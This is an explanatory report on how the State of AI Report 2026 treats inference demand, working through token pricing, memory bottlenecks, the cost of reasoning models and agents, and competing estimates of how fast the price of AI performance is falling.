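# Inference demand and the economics of computing in the State of AI Report 2026

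## What the State of AI Report 2026 is and what it says about computing

The *State of AI Report* is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence that covers research, industry, politics and safety. Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, published the ninth edition on 8 October 2026. Most of it concerns AI models and what they can do, but two of its nine topics are how large the business of running the models has become and what it takes to build the computers that run them. It is separate from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute.

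The report is a deck of 244 slides. Air Street Capital also put up a set of web pages, called Explore, that regroup the slides into the nine topics. Each page has an introductory essay, a list of findings, data tables to download, common questions and sources. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a long digest from a Korean community of AI developers, points out a habit that runs through these pages: in almost every paragraph Benaich adds what the figure does not measure. Readers should not add contracted computing power to operating power, for example, because a contract is only an agreement on paper and operating power is already running machines. A government's pledge to an AI program is likewise not money it has spent. (Some charts on the web pages are older than the final slides, so the two versions do not always match.)

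Benaich has a financial interest in AI. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the edition, Benaich (2026) writes of investing in AI companies since 2013 and names four of those investments in the passage on robotics: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, puts between $500,000 and $10 million into each company it backs, according to its *State of AI Report* page. Those sums are too small to pay for data centers, but early investors in AI companies gain when other investors expect demand for AI to keep growing, so any bias in the report is probably toward optimism. No AI vendor or lab sponsors the work, according to Benaich in the *State of AI Report* reference pages, which removes one source of influence but not the influence of the firm's own investments.

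The text also mixes sourced data with first-person opinion. Benaich reports Anthropic's measurement that its Claude models led 26% of the company's model research and development in August. The claim that people who get little out of AI have a "human skill issue" is Benaich's own view. The text contains enough opinions that PyTorchKR labeled each one as the author's.

### The forecasting record

Benaich ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later, which gives readers something better than reputation to go on. The accuracy audit on the State of AI Report website covers 59 predictions from the editions of 2018 to 2024: 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. That is a 53% success rate on full hits, or 59% with half credit for the partial ones. The 2025 edition did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. Results differ a good deal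 by subject:

| Subject of prediction (2018 to 2024 editions) | Graded | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

An argument about chips and their financing falls mostly under hardware and investment, where the report's past predictions have a weak record. The investment score is based on only four predictions, though, and would have been 63% if one of the two misses had come true. The misses were a 2018 prediction that Chinese and American technology companies would spend over $5 billion buying European machine learning companies, and a 2023 prediction that financial institutions would launch debt funds to pay for AI chips. According to Benaich, the misses tend to get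 the timing wrong more than the direction. For instance, the 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, and that happened later.

These scores may be a little high, because Benaich does the grading and some of it looks generous. The 2023 edition predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated for misuse in the 2024 US election. State of AI Report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, counts this as a partial hit, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time." It also gives a hit to the prediction that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of inference chips, and notes that the 2024 slides had broadened the wording to include "builds". That change is hard to reconcile with the audit's rule that nobody edits a prediction after publication, although the scorecard discloses it.

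Benaich also defends the success rate by saying that most of the predictions concern unlikely events. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) put that question to users of the forecasting site. The 31 who answered expected about four of the eight to be judged true, so they did not regard that year's list as a set of unlikely events. In the report's own scoring, five were true.

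None of the nine open predictions for 2027 gives a figure for the price of AI, the labs' revenue or spending on data centers. Readers will therefore learn little from next year's grading about whether the 2026 edition was right on computing. The closest thing to a test was the 2025 edition's prediction that opposition to data centers would sweep the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. Benaich graded it a partial hit in October because the opposition had become a campaign issue but the November vote was still to come.

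### The argument on computing

Benaich argues this under two headings, "AI inference is becoming a vast business" and "More AI requires financing, construction, and local consent". Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. Even so, the combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Four US hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, are investing about $733 billion in chips, buildings and other lasting assets in 2026. The buildings also need the consent of people who live nearby or share a power grid with them.

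Revenue is price times quantity, so it can rise steeply while prices fall steeply only if customers buy far more, move to more expensive models, or both.

The price and revenue figures both come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the fall in price, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue. Epoch AI's data therefore can't serve as an independent check on these figures in Benaich's report.

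Local consent depends partly on towns, but states have stepped in too. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection to the state's grid. Developers must disclose their electricity needs, water use, ownership and effects on the community. Pending requests came to more than 474 gigawatts, of which about 90%, or some 425 gigawatts, was for data centers. All the AI computing in the world draws only tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so much of the Texas queue is probably speculative. In Virginia, regulators ordered the utility Dominion Energy to develop a mandatory "contribution in aid of construction", a customer's payment toward the grid equipment its connection requires. The bank Morgan Stanley expected the Texas audit to disrupt timing in the near term rather than signal a collapse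 in demand. That seems right, but delay is expensive for a company that has already ordered its chips.

### Training, inference and tokens

Training a model and using it have separate costs. In training, an AI lab (a company that develops models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is good. The lab pays for most of this before the model has any customers. Inference, which means running the trained model, costs money every time someone uses the model.

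Training and inference also need different data centers. In a 2025 policy paper, Anthropic expected that training the most advanced models would require 5-gigawatt data centers in 2028, while inference would need a broad network of sites around the country. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that inference now takes up about two thirds of all AI computing, up from one third in 2023. Activant is an investment firm, and the split is hard to observe from outside, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact shares.

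Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a few letters or a short word, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Individuals mostly pay labs a flat monthly subscription, or nothing, and their use is limited. Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay per token, at a price set per million tokens. The tokens a model writes generally cost more than those it reads.

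Suppose a lab charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A request with 3,000 tokens of instructions and documents costs 0.6 cents to read, and a 1,000-token answer costs 1 cent to write, for a total of 1.6 cents. A business that sends a million such requests a month pays $16,000.

How a lab charges determines who bears the cost of heavy use. When a lab bills per token, a customer who doubles their use doubles both what they pay and what they cost the lab to serve. A subscriber who does the same brings in no extra revenue and can cost the lab more than the subscription fee. Prices also vary by model and provider, and Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price captures all activity.

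Accountants separate capital expenditure, or capex, from operating cost. Capex buys things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating cost covers ongoing expenses, such as electricity, repairs and salaries. Capex takes cash at once but reduces profit gradually. If a company pays $300,000 for a server and expects to use it for five years, it spends all the cash in the first year but records a cost of only $60,000 that year. Accountants call this yearly charge depreciation.

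### From the customer to the chip maker

Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a commentator's summary of another group's market study, follows a payment through the industry. A programmer pays $100 to Cursor, a company whose coding tool runs on other companies' models. Cursor pays roughly $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI for tokens, and the lab pays roughly $30 to a cloud company for computing. These are round numbers for one kind of product. A ChatGPT subscriber, by contrast, pays the lab directly.

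On these numbers, Cursor keeps $40 and the lab keeps $30. Each has to pay its staff out of that, and the lab also has to pay to train its next model. The three companies can report revenue of $100, $60 and $30, which adds up to $190 of AI revenue from $100 of customer spending.

The same double counting happens when a cloud company resells a lab's models, so Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* subtracts $11 billion for Microsoft's resale of OpenAI models and $7 billion for Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic. The $7 billion is Dubach's assumption, since the companies do not disclose the figure.

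The cloud company's $30 goes toward electricity, staff and data centers, and chips make up most of the value of what is inside an AI data center. The best-known seller is Nvidia, which took in $75.2 billion from data centers in one quarter in the first half of 2026, at a gross margin of 74.9%, according to Maheshwari's *The Inference Market Map*. That margin means Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, but before paying for research and overheads. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

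Some companies fill more than one place in this chain. Google trains models, rents out computers and designs its own chips, and Epoch AI counts both Google and Amazon among the chip makers in its data, alongside Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. When a customer pays Google for its Gemini model, much of the money may stay within the company. The hyperscalers also buy chips for purposes other than serving the labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the leading labs still used less than half of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. Benaich's $733 billion covers four hyperscalers, while Epoch AI tracks the spending of five (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), so their totals are not directly comparable.

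The cloud company also has to pay for the chips and the building before any of the programmer's $100 reaches it. It then earns the money back over several years, $30 at a time. When it orders chips in 2026, it is guessing how many tokens people will want in 2028 and later, and at what price.

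## Why reasoning models and agents need more inference

Demand for tokens depends on how many people use AI and, even more, on what they use it for. A question to a chatbot takes a few thousand tokens, while an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, can take millions for one job.

### What a model computes when it answers

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. Chips compute a response from these parameters and the user's text in two stages.

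The chips start with the prompt, which contains the question and any instructions, documents or earlier conversation. They turn each token into a list of numbers and pass it through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the list by its own parameters and also mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. Attention lets the model connect the word "it" to a noun ten words back, for example. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chips can process thousands of its tokens at the same time.

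Then the model generates the answer one token at a time. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. The chips add that token to the text and run it through all the layers to get the next one. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 of these passes, which have to run one after another because each pass needs the token from the previous one.

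A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count toward the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token.

Take an imaginary model with 30 billion parameters, all active. It needs about 60 billion operations per token. A question with 3,000 tokens of prompt and a 1,000-token answer therefore needs about 240 trillion. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, so in principle it could finish in a quarter of a second. (This rule leaves out most of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text. For short texts that hardly matters, but at 100,000 tokens attention could take more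 arithmetic than everything else in a model of this size. Newer designs reduce it.)

In practice the answer takes far longer than a quarter of a second, and the arithmetic is not what slows it down.

### Why memory is often the bottleneck

At two bytes per parameter, the imaginary model takes up 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory. To generate one token, the chip has to move all 60 gigabytes from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. With one user, the chip spends over 99% of its time waiting for data, and a 1,000-token answer takes 18 seconds.

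Processing the prompt is much more efficient than generating the output, because the chip moves the parameters once and applies them to all 3,000 tokens. This is a large part of why labs charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

Operators reduce this waiting by batching, or generating answers for many users at once. If 100 users share a batch, the chip moves the parameters once per pass for all of them, so each user accounts for a hundredth of the transfer. With the numbers above, about 300 users could share a batch before arithmetic became the limit. But an operator can only fill a batch if enough requests arrive at about the same time. A busy service therefore produces tokens more cheaply than a quiet one on the same chips, which favors large providers.

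Memory limits batching. Chips store intermediate results for each token they have processed, in what engineers call the KV cache, to avoid redoing the attention work on the whole text for every new token. In a typical design, the imaginary model would need about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 2.5 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the parameters take up 60, so only eight such texts fit, rather than 300. One text of 100,000 tokens would not fit at all. Operators get around this by spreading a model over several chips and compressing the stored results, but each chip still serves fewer customers when texts are long.

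The provider can also reuse the stored results when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, instead of processing that text again. Providers usually pass on some of the saving as a discount. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged about a tenth of the normal price for reused tokens on their leading models. Providers keep the results only for a limited time, so a customer who returns too late may pay the full price again.

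### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. It might try an approach, find a mistake and start over, and the user often sees only a summary. Benaich credits OpenAI's o-series models with making reasoning useful at scale. Reasoning adds to the expensive part of inference, because the model has to generate the working one token at a time.

At the earlier example prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the question above costs 1.6 cents. If the model first writes 9,000 tokens of working, the cost rises to 10.6 cents, nearly seven times as much, for an answer of the same length. At the one-user speed above, the wait grows from 18 seconds to three minutes. How much working a model writes depends on the question and on settings the customer can often choose, so no single multiplier applies to all reasoning models.

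Training these models also requires generating a lot of text. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the lab adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. So some of what looks like training is the same token-by-token generation used to serve customers.

### Agents

An agent repeats this process at every step. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug. The model writes a command to search the code, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the result. The model's only record of the task is the text it receives, so for the next step the software resends the instructions and the original request, along with the first command and its result. This text, called the agent's context, grows with every step.

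Take a task of 50 steps that starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 tokens per step. The first step reads 10,000 tokens, the next reads 12,000, and the last reads 108,000. Altogether the agent reads

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (50 × 49 ÷ 2) = 2,950,000 tokens.

Only 108,000 of these tokens are new. The model already processed the other 2,842,000 at an earlier step, so they can be cached. If the lab bills cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, they cost as much as 284,200 full-price tokens. With the 108,000 new ones, the total is equivalent to about 392,000 full-price tokens, so caching cuts the bill for reading by 87%.

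If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step and its tools supply the rest, the agent also generates a total of 25,000 output tokens over the task. The table compares the costs at the example prices.

| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat question | 3,000 | 1,000 | $0.016 |
| Chat question to a reasoning model | 3,000 | 10,000 | $0.106 |
| 50-step agent, every token at full price | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | $6.15 |
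| 50-step agent, rereading at a tenth of the price | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | $1.03 |
| The same agent with 1,500 more tokens of working per step, which it then discards | 2,950,000 | 100,000 | $1.78 |

Even with caching, the agent costs about 65 times as much as the chat question. That may still be cheap if the agent saves a programmer an hour.

The cost also rises faster than the number of steps. A task of 100 steps would read 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as the task of 50. For this reason many agents shorten their context as they go, for example by replacing old material with a summary. If the agent in the example could get back to 10,000 tokens after step 25, it would read 1.7 million tokens instead of 2.95 million, at the risk of losing a detail that it needs later. (The summary itself would cost some tokens.)

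People accept these costs because agents do better with better tools, context and feedback. Benaich cites a controlled study of GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, on 100 coding tasks. Changing all three without changing the model raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%. Better context need not be longer, but extra feedback usually means more steps and more text to reread.

Agents are also harder than chatbots for the companies that run the chips to serve. CoreWeave's *From Experimentation to Production* points out that a chatbot answers and then frees the chip, while an agent keeps sending requests and may start other agents. CoreWeave rents out AI computing, so it benefits if customers expect to need a lot of it. It cites a projection by the research firm Futurum that spending on agentic and reasoning inference will grow 219% in 2026, from about $36 billion in 2025, and reach $546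 billion by 2030. This implies spending of about $115 billion in 2026 and growth of about 48% a year after that, so even this optimistic projection assumes that growth will slow after 2026.

### Where the growth in tokens comes from

Alphabet said in October 2026 that customers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. That was 40% more than three months earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. At that pace, the volume would nearly quadruple in a year. Amazon's cloud business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire history before that, according to Activant Capital. If growth was steady, the volume was at least doubling every quarter. Smaller companies also handle large volumes. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes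 an inference platform, little known to consumers, that processes tens of trillions of tokens a day.

Totals like these can rise because more people use AI, because each person gives it more tasks, because each task takes more tokens, or because the labs use more themselves. The best public evidence for separating these causes comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. The study compares people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff up to June 2026. It used automated classifiers to sort requests by type and difficulty, so that nobody had to read users' messages. Benaich relies on OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), for evidence on who is taking up agents.

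The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who are not software developers. Since August 2025, their number had risen 137-fold among personal accounts, 189-fold among business accounts and 12-fold within OpenAI. Benaich thinks this shows a much larger opportunity than the name "coding agent" suggests, but notes that the growth began from small numbers. Even in June, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active personal users and 17.3% of its business users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. At companies outside OpenAI, the average legal worker produced only 1.9% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. Chatbots are growing more slowly from a far larger base. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from about 650 million a year before, Rijo reports.

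A user who runs several agents at once can delegate more tasks in a day. Within OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users had five or more agents running at once at some point during one week in June. This was uncommon outside the company, where about two thirds of users never ran more than one at a time. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

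**More tokens per task.** Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long users' requests would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share with at least one request of over an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. A model made these time estimates from a 0.1% sample of users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. The measure also counts users by their biggest request of the month, so it would rise if people made more requests, even if the typical request stayed the same. The rise from 2.1% to 25.6% is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

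The study doesn't give the number of tokens per task, but its figures allow a rough comparison of agents with chatbots. Among personal accounts, fewer than 1% of users produced 16.5% of all output tokens with Codex, so the average Codex user generated at least about 20 times as many tokens with it as the average user did with ChatGPT. Among business accounts, 17.3% of users produced 63.3% of the tokens with Codex, which gives a ratio of about ten. Part of the gap must exist because heavy users of AI are likely to try agents first. But the figures cover only output tokens, so they leave out all the rereading, where agents differ most from chatbots.

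Inference use has risen most steeply in the labs' own research. The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 by mid-August, according to the investor Tunguz, who took the numbers from an OpenAI chart. Fortune (2026) also reported the August figure. Tunguz puts the 90th percentile at more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach up to $23,000 a day.

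At the example prices, $600 would pay for about 580 of the 50-step tasks above, so OpenAI's researchers must be running much longer jobs or using more expensive models, and probably both. Much of this work runs unattended. In August, according to Tunguz's figures, OpenAI's research staff got about 25 hours of agent work for every eight-hour human shift. Benaich describes a small public example, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a model, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats the process all night. At that pace, it could run nearly 100 experiments in eight hours.

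The evidence suggests that agents are raising demand mainly by increasing the number of tokens per user, rather than the number of users. Nearly all OpenAI staff were already using Codex by June, so new users could add little, yet the median researcher was generating 56 times as many tokens as in November 2025. The median rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. But OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to how fast customers will follow, because they know the models well, had company training, and can use as much AI as they like without paying for it.

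### Whether token counts measure demand

Investors want to know how much computing people will pay for. A rising token count shows that computers are processing more text, but for several reasons this may not mean that people will pay for more computing.

Companies count tokens in different ways. The 50-step task uses nearly 3 million tokens if all processed tokens are counted, but 25,000 if only output tokens are. If customers switch from chatbots to agents, the count of all tokens will rise sharply, mostly because of rereading that costs the provider little. Tokens also differ by model. A token from a model with 300 billion active parameters takes about ten times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 30 billion, but each counts as one token. Growth in tokens therefore overstates growth in computing if the new use is mostly cached text or small models, and understates it if customers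 are moving to larger models.

Free use increases the number of tokens processed but brings in no money directly. During the period Johnston and colleagues studied, OpenAI opened Codex to users of its free and low-cost Go plans, which probably accounts for some of the growth in personal users. Free users can become paying customers or bring in advertising revenue, but their token use isn't evidence that they would pay for it.

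Subscriptions hide a subsidy for heavy users. A person who pays $20 a month and gives an agent one 50-step task a day uses about $31 of tokens a month at the example prices. List prices include a margin, so these tokens cost the lab less than $31 to supply. The lab may not lose money on this customer, but it may well lose money on someone who runs ten such tasks a day. If the lab tightens its limits or charges by the token, some of that use will disappear.

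Agents waste some tokens by going down wrong paths, rereading files they don't need and failing. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and they failed 75% of the time at writing complex inference code, Udinmwen reports. If a failed attempt uses as many tokens as a successful one, a 46% success rate means paying for about 2.2 attempts per finished task on average. Customers who pay by the token also pay for failures, so this waste counts as revenue for now, but better models could remove much of it. People also waste tokens through "tokenmaxxing", slang for running up as much AI use as possible, which has caused trouble at some companies. Microsoft has joined those cracking down on it and is changing its internal guidance to hold down costs, ITPro reports.

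Even tokens that do what the user wanted vary in value. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* points out that every number in the Codex study comes from the company that sells Codex. Virtualization Review (2026) makes the more basic objection that output tokens are not the same thing as completed work, better work or economic value. The kind of use can be surprising as well. The investment firm a16z worked with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, on a study of 100 trillion tokens, and was struck by how much of the use was roleplay. People do pay for entertainment, but a forecast based on office work would miss it. (The sample is also smaller than it sounds: Google's API handles that many tokens in a little over two days.)

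Internal use at labs such as OpenAI is the clearest case of inference that no customer pays for. So far the cost looks small next to sales. At the August median of about $600 per researcher per day, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use about $150 million of inference, while the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in late summer. The heaviest users pull the average above the median, but the labs' own agents probably account for only a small part of the boom. They still take up chips, and the median researcher's use rose about 40-fold between late March and mid-August.

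The growth in demand is still real. Businesses that pay by the token have a reason to avoid waste, and they are using agents more. The average engineer at the companies in the Codex study now produces 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex, five times the share at the start of 2026. The token counts don't show how far this will go. In separate data on its business customers, OpenAI finds that 21% of weekly users at the most advanced firms use plugins, which connect an agent to a company's own data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% within OpenAI. Customers may be a year or two behind OpenAI's staff, or they may never use agents as heavily because they have to pay for them.

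## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Benaich thinks that falling prices make it economical for customers to delegate more work to agents. He bases this on Epoch AI's figure that prices fall 47% each quarter, or roughly 13-fold each year.

### How Epoch AI measures the price

The price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Roodman and Luke Emberson, both of Epoch AI, estimated it for five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess.

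A model usually costs more and gets more questions right when it writes out more reasoning, so Epoch AI draws a curve of cost against score for each model. According to Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Epoch AI then overlays the curves of many models to find the cheapest way to reach a chosen score at each date. The score might be 70% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, or 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems.

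Suppose the cheapest way to reach 70% costs 10 cents a question in January, and in April a new model reaches the same score for 5.3 cents. The price at fixed performance has fallen 47%, even if the first model still costs 10 cents and none of its customers switch. After four quarters at that rate, the remaining share of the original price is

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079.

That is about 8%, a 12.7-fold fall, which Benaich and Epoch AI round to 13. Over two years the price would fall about 160-fold.

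Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an extreme example. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. (They call the earlier model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini on the date they give.) At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 45-fold in 18 months.

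The rate of decline depends on the subject and on how new the level of performance is. Prices fell 50–52% a quarter on the math benchmarks and 39–43% on the games. The price of a given score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, a lab has only a few months to earn much from each advance.

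### How other estimates compare

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), was much less precise, ranging from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall a year depending on the benchmark and score. It tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above each score threshold. The 2026 estimate uses the cost per question instead, so it also captures changes in how many tokens a model needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, reports that the cost per task fell about 30-fold over the previous year.

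These estimates all follow the cheapest model at a given level. A price index has to cover the whole market, and the best attempt so far gives a far slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu combined benchmark scores into a single capability number for each model and fitted the equation

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect.

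Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers, which improve every year. From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

| Estimate | What it follows | Times cheaper per year |
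|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level | About 30 |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price at a fixed level of performance | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | Token price at equal capability, whole market | 1.7 |

A 40% fall is very different from a 92% fall, and averaging over the whole market explains only a little of the gap. Zhu also followed the cheapest listing alone. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell about 37% a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell about 57%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from tokens, since a newer model may need much less working to reach the same score. The periods differ too. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data covered only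 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure. (An earlier version of the paper did report a result per task, which Zhu has withdrawn.)

Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough to allow a modest fall or rise. But CatalystNeuro finds that the decline is speeding up. Both could be right if the lowest price of passing a test keeps falling while typical list prices stay the same.

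Benchmarks are a weak point in all of these estimates. If test questions leak into the training data, a small model can match a large model's score without being as capable, and its low price then looks like progress. Zhu found signs consistent with leaks in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the estimated annual fall in price to between 29% and 32%. Nobody has published a similar check on Epoch AI's figure, so 13-fold is best read as a rate for benchmarks. The rate for ordinary work is unknown and probably lower.

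### List prices, task costs and total bills

TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's figure is not an average price. A customer who always buys the best model may see no fall in price. Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, while the average list price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year. The whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models being released at similar prices.

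List prices also vary widely between models. The table shows three examples from late 2025 and the cost of running the 50-step agent task described earlier on each, assuming rereading costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Model | Type | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Leading closed model | $5.00 | $25.00 | $2.59 |
| GPT-5 nano | Cheap closed model | $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.03 |
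| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight model | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.12 |

All three now have successors, but prices still vary widely. In the third quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) described output prices as clustered at the high and low ends, with one frontier model in between.

The cheapest model in the table costs about a ninetieth as much per attempt as the most expensive, but it would fail at many tasks that the expensive one can do. PitchBook therefore recommends comparing models by

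cost per completed task = (tokens in × price in + tokens out × price out) × expected attempts.

PitchBook adds that a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries is not cheaper. By the formula alone it would be 25% cheaper, so the conclusion depends on other costs, such as the time a person spends checking the failures. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), from an investment firm, describes a company that budgeted ten cents for each run of an agent, but the cost passed $1.50 as the agent retried and corrected itself.

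Now suppose the price per token falls by 47% a quarter for a year, while a task comes to use 20 times as many tokens. The new bill is

20 × 0.079 = 1.58

times the old one, an increase of about 58%. The bill falls only if token use grows less than 12.7-fold. This is a generous case, because Epoch AI's 13-fold fall is in the cost per question and token prices seem to have fallen more slowly. At Zhu's 40% a year, the same customer would pay 12 times as much. Moving from chat to agents can easily increase use by that much. The 50-step task cost about 65 times as much as a chat question, so even after a 12.7-fold price cut it would cost five times as much as the question did before.

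The price customers pay per token is somewhere between the list price and Epoch AI's measure. Customers get discounts, reuse cached text and switch to cheaper models. YipitData, a market data company, found that the average price per token on OpenRouter fell about 15% in the first three months of 2026. At that rate, it would fall 48% in a year. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch models to save money, so other customers' prices probably fell less.

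The price of a token can differ from the provider's cost of serving it, because labs can sell below cost to win customers or well above it when they have no close rival. Labs rarely publish that cost. Their total spending on computing has risen steeply even as the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Total spending also depends on how much computing Anthropic uses, so the increase does not show whether serving a token has become cheaper.

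### Why the price falls

Better chips do more arithmetic and move more data per dollar. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, arrived in large numbers in 2025, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists them among the sources of that year's progress. But chips cannot explain most of the fall in price. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing. If they are comparing compound rates, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, since six such steps multiply to about 13. Cheaper computing would then account for only about a sixth of the fall.

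Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chip. Operators can store each parameter in one byte instead of two, which slightly reduces accuracy. The imaginary model with 30 billion parameters would take up 30 gigabytes instead of 60, and the chip could read it from memory in 9 milliseconds instead of 18. In another technique, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Caching also lowers customers' bills, and YipitData names its growing use as a cause of falling prices. Caching probably has little effect on Epoch AI's figure, because benchmark questions have little text in common. Engineers understand these methods well, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one affects the market price.

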